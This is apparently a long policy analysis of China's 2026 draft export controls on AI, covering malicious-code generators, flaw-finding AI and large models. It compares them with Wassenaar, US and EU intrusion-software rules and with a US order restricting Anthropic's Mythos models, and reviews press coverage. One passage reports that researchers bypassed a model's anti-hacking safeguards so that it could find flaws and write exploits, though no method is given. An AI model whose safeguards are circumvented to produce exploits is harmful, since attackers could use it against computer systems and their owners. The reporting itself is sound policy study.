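China has no vote on these lists and no duty to follow them. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 participating states, including Russia and India but not China. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (2010) confirms that China is not a member and records five rounds of talks with the group between 2004 and 2008. A country can adopt the lists without joining. Israel does so automatically under its own law, according to Hinck.

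### Why researchers objected, and what changed

The American attempt to apply the 2013 controls is a warning for anyone drafting a similar rule. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, proposed a version that would have required exporters to describe their products' technical capabilities by letter. The bureau said companies would need licences for commercial penetration-testing products, which test a network by attacking it with permission. They might also need one for any exploit they sent abroad or shared with a foreign national. According to Hinck, the bureau removed an existing exemption for commercially available software and offered none for security research.

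The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments. According to its later summary in *Information Security Controls* (2021), critics said the rule covered more than its drafters intended, burdened legitimate trade and could cripple research. Symantec and FireEye, two security companies, pointed out that the definition might cover defensive products, which also hook into a computer's system and modify its code.

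The control on know-how was the main threat to research. If an American researcher found a flaw in a German company's software and wrote a short exploit to prove it, an explanation of how the exploit worked could count as technology for developing intrusion software. The researcher might then need a licence before warning the company, and criminals could find and use the same flaw while the application was pending.

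The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal and went back to the other Wassenaar members. They refused to accept narrower wording in December 2016 but agreed to three changes a year later:

- The controls on tools now refer to the "command and control" of intrusion software. The earlier wording covered anything specially designed to operate or communicate with it.
- The controls on know-how no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".
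- Software that only delivers updates, with the permission of the system's owner or administrator, is exempt.

"Vulnerability disclosure" means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, to get it fixed. "Cyber incident response" means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for handling it. The researcher in the example could now warn the German company without a licence. The exemption depends on the recipient and the purpose, so it would not cover sending the same know-how to a colleague who had no part in the repair. Hinck also noted that the members had not changed the broad definition of intrusion software, and doubted whether the changes protected legitimate tools that served other purposes.

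The members took more than four years to correct these faults. The Chinese ministries allowed 30 days for comments. The spokesperson announced no exemption for people who fix flaws or respond to attacks, though the control points may contain one.

### The American and European rules today

The United States finally adopted the controls in October 2021, and they took effect early the next year. The bureau's stated reason was that these tools could be used for surveillance and espionage or to disrupt networks. It also created an exemption, called License Exception ACE, which sorts exports mainly by buyer and country:

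- Buyers in most countries, including most allied governments, can receive the tools without a licence.
- Government buyers in countries on several US lists of concern generally need one, even for defensive work.
- Private buyers in a smaller group of countries, including China and Russia, need one unless they belong to a favoured category, such as banks and hospitals, or the export serves vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
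- The exemption never applies to embargoed countries, or when the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

An American company could therefore sell an attack-generating tool to a Japanese bank without a licence, while the proposed ban would stop a Chinese company from selling an AI-driven one to any foreign buyer. The bureau expected its rule to have little effect on trade. Exporters made 980 shipments, worth about $39 million, in 2020 under the existing control categories that the rule amended, and only 120 went to countries where the exemption would not normally apply. MOFCOM has published no comparable estimate.

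The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) also answer practical questions that the Chinese draft leaves open. An American security tester who attacks a foreign client's network from a server in the United States is not exporting the tool, because it stays there. Downloading the tool onto the client's network first may require a licence. Taking it abroad temporarily on a laptop usually falls under another exemption.

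Whether a licence is needed can depend on small differences between recipients. An American specialist may train the security staff of a private partner in one of the restricted countries without a licence, but needs one if officials of that country's government will attend the same session.

The EU list, whose latest version took effect in November 2025, contains the same controls on intrusion tools. Its exemption for defenders covers only know-how, while the American exemption also covers the tools themselves. The EU list separately controls equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a national scale, but only if it extracts and indexes the content of messages, searches it by personal details such as names or email addresses, and maps people's contacts. Systems designed for marketing or checking network quality are exempt.

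Article 5 of the EU's dual-use regulation also requires exporters to get a licence for surveillance tools that are not on the list if the authorities say that the tools may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) records, for example, that Bulgarian law requires a licence for unlisted items when Article 5's conditions are met. The European rules therefore largely address what governments might do to their own people, a danger that MOFCOM's spokesperson did not mention.

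### American controls on AI models

The compute threshold in the Chinese draft, 10²⁶ training operations, first appeared in American policy. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies that trained models above that level to report their plans and safety-test results to the government. The order did not restrict exports, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Chinese ministries probably borrowed the figure, but they would use it to decide which models need an export licence.

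In January 2025 the Biden administration turned the figure into an export control. Its "AI diffusion" rule required licences to export the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with an exception for companies based in certain allied countries. Officials feared that adversaries would use such models to develop weapons or conduct cyberattacks. The rule exempted published weights, as well as unpublished models trained with less computing power than the most powerful published one. The control would therefore have loosened as open models improved, much as the Chinese top-ten test would stop covering a model once enough others had overtaken it.

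The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying that it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). If the Chinese ministries adopt their entry on large models, China will have a standing licence rule similar to the one the United States designed and then abandoned.

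The second American attempt was much more sudden. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

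The order came after another American company warned that researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. Without those safeguards, the model could find unknown flaws and write working exploits. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

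The government did not publish the order, but a reporter saw a copy. Lutnick's stated reason in the order was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The order's legal basis was doubtful. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no software or technology changes hands. Lutnick treated API access as an export anyway, a step that Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented. Mayer Brown noted that Congress was still considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the bureau lacked that power. An Anthropic customer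 with employees in Canada sued. According to S&P Global (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions. He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access returned on 1 July.

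### How the official reasons differ

Lutnick and MOFCOM's spokesperson both feared that people abroad would use AI to attack computer systems. Lutnick named foreign military intelligence, with China and Russia as examples, while the spokesperson warned of non-state actors and malicious entities and said the draft targeted no country. Lutnick was also reacting to a reported weakness in a particular product, whereas the spokesperson cited no incident. Both governments then chose a rule that applied to buyers worldwide, whether or not they were under suspicion.

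The Chinese and American controls differed most on API access. MOFCOM would leave API access to restricted large models uncontrolled, which makes sense if the developer's safeguards hold. Lutnick restricted API access because officials believed that Anthropic's safeguards had failed. The American order ended when the safeguards improved, but China's published thresholds for large models include no test of safeguards.

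The June order is a poor model in other respects. Lutnick imposed it on one company by private letter, without public consultation. The administration had already blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, some observers therefore suspected that the government was singling the company out. The Chinese ministries, by contrast, proposed general rules in public.

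### Where the Chinese draft follows precedent

The 2025 American rule and the June 2026 order are no longer in effect, and the Chinese entries are still proposals.

| | EU list, based on Wassenaar | US cyber rule, 2021 | US model-weights rule, 2025 | US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Object controlled** | Tools and know-how for intrusion software | The same | Model weights | Access to two models | Malicious-code AI (ban); flaw-finding AI and large models (licence) |
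| **Test** | Special design | Special design, then buyer, country and use | 10²⁶ operations | Named models | Function for the cyber entries; size or rank for large models |
| **Open publication** | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Not at issue | Past releases exempt; new ones need an automatic licence, unavailable for banned technology |
| **Remote access** | Not clearly settled | Not an export if the tool stays in the US | Not covered | Licence required | Free for restricted large models; unclear for banned technology |
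| **Exemptions for defenders** | Know-how for disclosure and incident response | The same, plus tools for many buyers | None specific | Trusted partners, from 26 June | None announced |
| **Stated reason** | International security commitments; originally also repression | Surveillance, espionage and disruption | Weapons and cyberattacks | Foreign military intelligence | Non-state actors and malicious entities |

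There is strong precedent for controlling tools made to produce malicious code, but the proposed ban is stricter than the rules of Wassenaar members, which require a licence for such tools rather than banning their export to every country. An advantage of a ban is that buyers cannot get round it by lying to licensing officials, but the American exemption shows that a government can treat buyers such as banks and hospitals separately.

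The proposed licence for vulnerability discovery has almost no precedent. The American bureau does not control information about finding flaws, and the EU list's definition of intrusion software expressly excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, which researchers use to find flaws. The nearest parallel is the June order, which lasted 18 days and which a customer challenged in court.

As written, the draft is also stricter about publication. European and US export rules do not apply to tools their authors have published without restrictions, even if the tools can generate malicious code, whereas the Chinese ban would cover new releases. The Chinese rule is easier to defend for dangerous tools. The difference is slight for large models because of the automatic licences.

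Foreign controls offer some support for the chip-design entries, but not for the reason the ministry put first. The EU controls software for designing chips with the newest type of transistor, and the know-how for making them. China's 14-nanometre threshold would cover considerably older technology. American rules list the reasons for controlling each item, which for the cyber tools are national security and anti-terrorism. The Chinese catalogue does not list reasons, so an exporter cannot tell which of the 23 AI entries the ministries consider a cyber danger.

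The ministries could copy the 2017 exemption for defenders without weakening the ban much. If they exempted the know-how a foreign maker needs to fix its product, the ban would not block warnings already allowed under China's 2021 rules on security flaws.

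## How observers received the justification

Commentators in October and November 2026 mostly discussed the draft in terms of rivalry with the United States, the protection of Chinese technology, or the paperwork companies would face. They rarely mentioned malicious code, the danger MOFCOM put first. Many foreign readers may never have heard of this concern, because the largest news agencies gave it one sentence or none.

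### Malicious code in the news reports

The Associated Press did not mention malicious code. Its report described a "technology race" between China and countries including the United States. Its examples of the proposed bans were models trained on sensitive data and agents for defence and similar uses. It quoted the spokesperson's aims, such as keeping AI under human control, but not the threat behind them. PBS News and Fortune ran the same text under different headlines. The PBS News headline gave national security risks as China's stated reason, while Fortune's was "After years of U.S. export bans, China plans its own".

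In the version AsiaOne published, Reuters first mentioned malicious software in the tenth of 15 sentences. Its opening sentence placed the draft in China's "geopolitical competition with Washington". But Reuters also gave useful context for the ministry's fear, reporting that models like Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing by showing how AI could strengthen cyberattacks, and had prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. A government in that position has good reason to control who gets such tools, though Reuters did not say this worry led to the draft.

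Among Chinese state media, only Xinhua gave much space to the threat of malicious code. Its report, by Xie and Huang, named malicious code first among the proposed bans and repeated three of the four sentences in the ministry's case. China Daily did not mention malicious code. Global Times left it out of its examples of the AI entries but included voiceprint recognition. Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, listed the rules' three main concerns as data security, sensitive uses and computing infrastructure.

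| Report | Main theme | Space for malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| AP, in PBS News | Technology race with the United States | None |
| Reuters, in AsiaOne | Rivalry with Washington, and what stays exempt | One sentence of 15 |
| Xinhua, by Xie and Huang | The ministry's explanation of the rules | First example of a ban, then three sentences |
| China Daily | Core technologies and continued openness | None |
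| Global Times | Preventing the outflow of core technology | Not among its examples |
| Yuyuan Tantian | Denial of a "China AI ban" | Not among its three main concerns |

China Daily and Global Times write in English for foreign readers, and both stressed that trade and research would continue. A warning about AI-written viruses would have fitted that message badly. But Xinhua named the malicious-code ban in its English report too, so the two papers probably chose to omit it themselves, without a general instruction to avoid the subject.

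### Taking the security reason at face value

Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at a Chinese machinery-industry institute, came closest to the ministry's argument. Zhao told Global Times that listing certain AI technologies was a new way to prevent proliferation and keep high-tech products from harming national security and international peace. In China Daily, Zhao called the proposal "a step forward in China's AI governance".

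Praise in state newspapers is weak evidence of the ministry's motives. Stronger evidence comes from Jack Burnham, a critic of Beijing at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China. In July, when the first reports of possible controls appeared, Burnham (2026) accepted that Beijing was discussing rules for its most advanced models because of what those models could do. However, he did not conclude that Washington should cooperate. He wanted Congress and the Trump administration to tighten controls on chips, and to work with Japan and the Netherlands to keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. An American official could therefore believe MOFCOM's warning and still see it as a reason to slow Chinese AI down.

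China's government had also been talking about AI risks for years. MIRI, an American AI-safety organisation, included several examples in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection it compiled in July 2026. In October 2023 the foreign ministry called for using AI technologies to prevent AI risks, and supported discussions at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 it renewed its call for a widely recognised safety framework. China and the United States were among the thirty countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. The spokesperson's language about human control and common security was therefore not new. But these commitments are general, and a government can hold them sincerely while writing an export list for other reasons.

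The draft could also be an opening for joint rules, since the spokesperson called for talks with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. In September, Beijing and Washington set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, and they had earlier agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, according to AsiaOne. Tools for generating malicious code would be a sensible subject for that dialogue, because the United States already controls similar tools and both governments fear attacks on their infrastructure.

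But the press coverage contains little support for this hope. Neither the AP nor Reuters quoted anyone who saw the draft as an offer to Washington, and MOFCOM has not said it would raise the ban in the dialogue. If China proposed matching controls, that would be much better evidence that it wants to stop proliferation than the draft is.

Zhao's example also weakens the security reading. As Global Times printed it, "core" large models would be banned from export and "important" ones would need a licence. In the draft, those words describe the training data. Restricting models on that basis would keep Chinese secrets in China, which has little to do with stopping dangerous technology from reaching terrorists or criminals. The exemption for open releases is also hard to reconcile with the security reading.

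Chinese export controls have long served more than one purpose. In a June study for China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch network of China specialists, Dechun Zhang and Ruoxin Su traced the controls back to the late 1990s, when China developed them mainly to follow the global trend towards military non-proliferation. They argued that the Export Control Law of 2020 marked a shift by letting policymakers safeguard national security more coherently and also practise economic statecraft, the use of trade rules to influence other states. The catalogue falls under a different law, but MOFCOM runs both systems. Given this history, the ministry probably had more than one motive in October.

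### Protecting core technology

Cui Fan, the trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the catalogue served to regulate the technology export market and safeguard China's economic and technological rights and interests. He complained that certain countries restricted Chinese research while directly or indirectly forcing Chinese companies to transfer technology. He said updating the catalogue could keep cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked".

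"Cherry-picking" describes a foreign company buying a Chinese start-up for its best invention, as Meta tried to do with Manus, but the term does not fit malicious code. Nobody in the coverage suggested that foreigners were taking China's best malicious-code tools, and a ministry worried about cherry-picking would have no reason to lead its case with such a tool.

Other Chinese supporters also described the listed technologies as valuable. Ren Qing, a partner at the Beijing law firm Global Law Office, told China Daily that the additions covered only core, foundational and advanced technologies. He said the targeted approach would safeguard "national security and development interests". MOFCOM gave development interests as one of its reasons in 2025 but not this year. Ren's description also fits poorly with a list of dangerous technologies, since a program that disguises a virus can be fairly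 simple.

The analysts and industry experts in the Global Times report linked the draft to China's shift from depending on imported technology to also exporting its own, which gives it more to lose. The newspaper added that China held about 60 per cent of the world's AI patents, and that overseas licensing deals for its new drugs had passed $130 billion in 2025. These figures help explain why a government would want an export list for AI and biomedicine, but they don't show whether the technologies on it are dangerous.

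An unnamed solar company executive made perhaps the frankest commercial case for the controls, telling Global Times that the catalogue would open up mature technologies while protecting advanced ones, and would prevent new technologies from losing momentum through "disorderly proliferation". The executive was using "proliferation", an arms-control term for the spread of weapons, to mean competitors copying a good product too soon. MOFCOM's phrase "improper spread" is vague enough to cover both meanings. Chen Gang, the chairman of the solar manufacturer Aiko, also welcomed the solar controls on commercial grounds, expecting them to shift competition "from price to quality and value".

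The best evidence for this reading dates from before the draft. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in July that MOFCOM had been consulting major AI and semiconductor companies about strategically important technology. Models, training data and chip designs reappear in the October draft, but malicious code was not among the headline subjects of the July plan. Earlier that month, Hsiao wrote in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* (2026) that both Beijing and Washington increasingly regarded leading models as strategic assets to control, not goods to export freely. The ministries may therefore have planned the controls around valuable technology and added the cyber entries later, or the July reports may have missed those entries. Only earlier versions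 of the annex could settle this, and the ministries have not published them.

The draft would give automatic licences to companies that publish their best models for free, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the government wants above all to protect its core technology. Supporters of that view answer that a published model contains the weights but usually not the training data, the full training method or the design of the computing cluster, and that the draft has entries for some of these. Companies can therefore give away a finished model and keep most of what they need to build the next one. Competitors could still study and adapt the weights, however, which is a large concession if the aim is to protect a lead.

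The core-technology reading explains more of the 23 AI entries than the ministry's stated reason does, but it does not easily explain the malicious-code ban, which the ministry listed first. China has no known export industry in AI virus generators to protect, so the stated reason explains that entry better.

### Leverage against Washington

The United States and China had already bargained over export controls in 2025. After talks in London that June, the United States lifted its controls on chip-design software, and China promised to license exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, to American companies. AmCham China, which represents American businesses in China, wrote in its account of the talks that using export controls for leverage "has become central".

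A broader truce followed on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended its "affiliates rule" for one year, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. The rule had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed party. China suspended its wider rare-earth controls in turn, and the two sides extended their tariff truce for a year. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* predicted that two presidential visits in 2026 would help keep relations stable. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. After the September visit, the governments agreed to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start discussions on AI.

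MOFCOM published the draft about three weeks later. The American suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end on 9 November unless Washington extended it, and Trump was to visit Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific summit in mid-November. The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, wrote in its headline that the controls came as the truce "frays" (Cabral, 2026, *China targets AI technology exports with new controls*).

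Cabral's report included comments from Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator now at the Asia Society Policy Institute. According to China Money Network's (2026) summary, Cutler warned that China's move showed how fragile the truce was, and that Washington might soon retaliate with its own restrictions. Her warning concerned the draft's likely effect, and the draft could damage the truce whether or not China meant to gain an advantage from it.

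Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the AP that the move could be "a response to Western countries posting sovereignty requirements" on AI and other key technologies, and that Beijing wanted to better regulate access to Chinese technology. On this reading, China would be imitating governments that keep their technology under national control more than pressuring them. Gary Ng, an economist at the French bank Natixis, saw the draft as part of a wider fragmentation in trade, investment and access to technology.

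The AI talks are only weak evidence against a strategic motive. In July, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) described the coming dialogue as a sign that the rivalry was changing rather than easing, because both governments were extending it to the rules that govern AI. If Li is right, a government that brings a list of controlled technologies to the talks has something to offer. A draft list is especially convenient because the ministries can narrow, delay or drop an entry without repealing a law.

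Licences can also be a source of pressure after the rules take effect. Yuyuan Tantian said that Washington sorted countries by sensitivity and that Anthropic's chief executive had proposed an alliance of democracies to control the AI supply chain. It said China would instead regulate the act of exporting technology, using objective and measurable standards. But officials who decide applications one by one can approve exports to one country quickly and leave another country's buyers waiting. AmCham China reported that in 2025 American companies still faced delays in getting rare-earth licences after China had promised to issue them, while Washington was slow to issue licences for Nvidia's H20 chips.

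There are good reasons to doubt that leverage was the main aim. Yuyuan Tantian reported that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026, months before Xi's visit to Washington, so the September talks cannot have prompted the work, though they may have influenced the date of publication. The ministry made no demand of the United States and set no condition for withdrawing the list. The draft would also put little pressure on American users of Chinese AI, who could still use models over the internet or download open ones, whereas rare-earth controls can stop a factory that has no other supplier.

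The malicious-code ban is even weaker as a bargaining tool. Under a ban, officials would have no licences to grant or delay, and Washington is unlikely to make concessions for access to Chinese virus generators. If Beijing wanted leverage, the licence rules for large models, chips and solar equipment were more likely to provide it.

A month after Cutler's warning, the United States announced new restrictions. On 16 November, the day after MOFCOM's comment period closed, the Commerce Department said it would require licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The department cited a "higher-than-normal risk" that the chips could end up in China. Data centres anywhere in the world would also need an American licence before using advanced chips to supply large amounts of computing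 power to companies headquartered in China.

The timing of the American measure fits Cutler's prediction, but the United States did not mention China's draft in its stated reason, and rules of this kind usually take months to write. This evidence does not justify calling it retaliation. The measure may still affect Chinese developers more than their own government's draft does. A Chinese company that wants to train a model in Malaysia could get an automatic licence from MOFCOM for its own computing centre but fail to get an American licence for the chips.

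China's foreign ministry reacted on 17 November, hours before Trump was due to arrive in Shenzhen. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of repeatedly stretching the meaning of national security and abusing export controls, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. American critics could make much the same accusation about MOFCOM's entries on chip design and polysilicon lines.

### Rules that companies can work with

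Lawyers and consultants were less concerned with the reason for the draft than with what their clients had to do right away. Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a Berlin consultancy, stressed that the registration duty applied immediately, even to exports already under way. Xu also pointed out that export control does not mean an export ban in most cases, and expected a full assessment of such a broad announcement to take time, according to China Money Network.

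Ting Peng, a partner at BZW Law Firm, said the duty to register could affect deals that few people would call technology exports, such as foreign investments, sales of intellectual property and company takeovers, particularly in biopharmaceuticals. China Briefing focused mainly on how the draft might affect foreign companies' access to key technologies.

Some Chinese businesspeople welcomed the draft because it made the limits clearer. A founder of an AI start-up that sells to foreign businesses told the *STAR Market Daily* (财联社, *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, 2026) that small developers had long had to guess where the limits lay, so many had been cautious about expanding abroad. A chief analyst at a large Chinese brokerage said foreign customers had also held back because they were unsure about the legal risks of Chinese models. Both expected the registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax to help.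 MiniMax registered models it was about to release as well as recent ones, so it was evidently planning further releases under the new system.

DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) described "more clearly defined" restrictions for companies expanding overseas. An Economic Times explainer, *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), concluded that Beijing wanted to keep control over how its AI technology left the country, but not to stop its spread.

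Some reports made the process sound more settled than it was. DeepSeek and MiniMax had only registered, and their models might still need licences once the final catalogue takes effect. Yet the headline of Stan (2026), *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, suggests that the two developers had passed a test, and the Economic Times explainer called the outcome an approval. Stan also relayed Yuyuan Tantian's assurance that companies could continue commercialising their products "as usual".

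The start-up founder and the brokerage analyst both spoke anonymously, and their businesses gain when foreign customers trust Chinese models. Their optimism depends on rules that nobody has seen in final form. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers who took part in the consultations before the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies' concerns had shaped the published version, but that people now wanted to know whether clearer operating guidance would follow.

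This reading explains why the ministries added automatic licences and a registration platform, but not why they chose these 40 technologies. A ministry could write clear rules for almost any list, and exporters would find them just as useful if the reason for them were commercial. These comments also do not help a security company that sells testing tools, because the founder and the analyst talked about general models.

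### Who has not been heard

Few of the people best placed to judge the ministry's warning have joined the debate. Three searches found no analysis of the draft by ChinaTalk, a widely read newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, and another found no comment from an AI-safety researcher. MIRI's collection comes closest, but it appeared three months before the draft, so it cannot count as support for it.

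The AP and Reuters reports don't quote any security researchers either. This is a loss, because people who write exploits and study malware could judge whether a ban on malicious-code generators would work and which legitimate products it might also cover. Their objections to the 2015 American proposal led to important changes in the international rules. Some may well have commented on the Chinese draft in specialist forums or submissions to the ministries.

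Neither the AP nor Reuters quoted an American or European official on the draft. Both published on the first day, and officials often respond in private, so the lack of quotes is weak evidence of what governments think. The Commerce Department's November rule shows that Washington still worries about China's access to computing power, but not whether American officials believe MOFCOM's account of malicious code or would welcome a Chinese ban that also protected American networks.

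Chinese AI companies have said little in their own names. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered, as the law required, and MiniMax informed its investors, but neither act shows whether the companies accept the security argument. They also have reason not to criticise the ministry that will decide on their licences.

The consultation could have filled some of these gaps, but a search after 15 November found no published submissions. Companies may have sent detailed objections to the control points, which outsiders will only be able to infer from changes in the final text. An added exemption for security testing, for example, would suggest that someone had raised the problem and that the ministries had listened.
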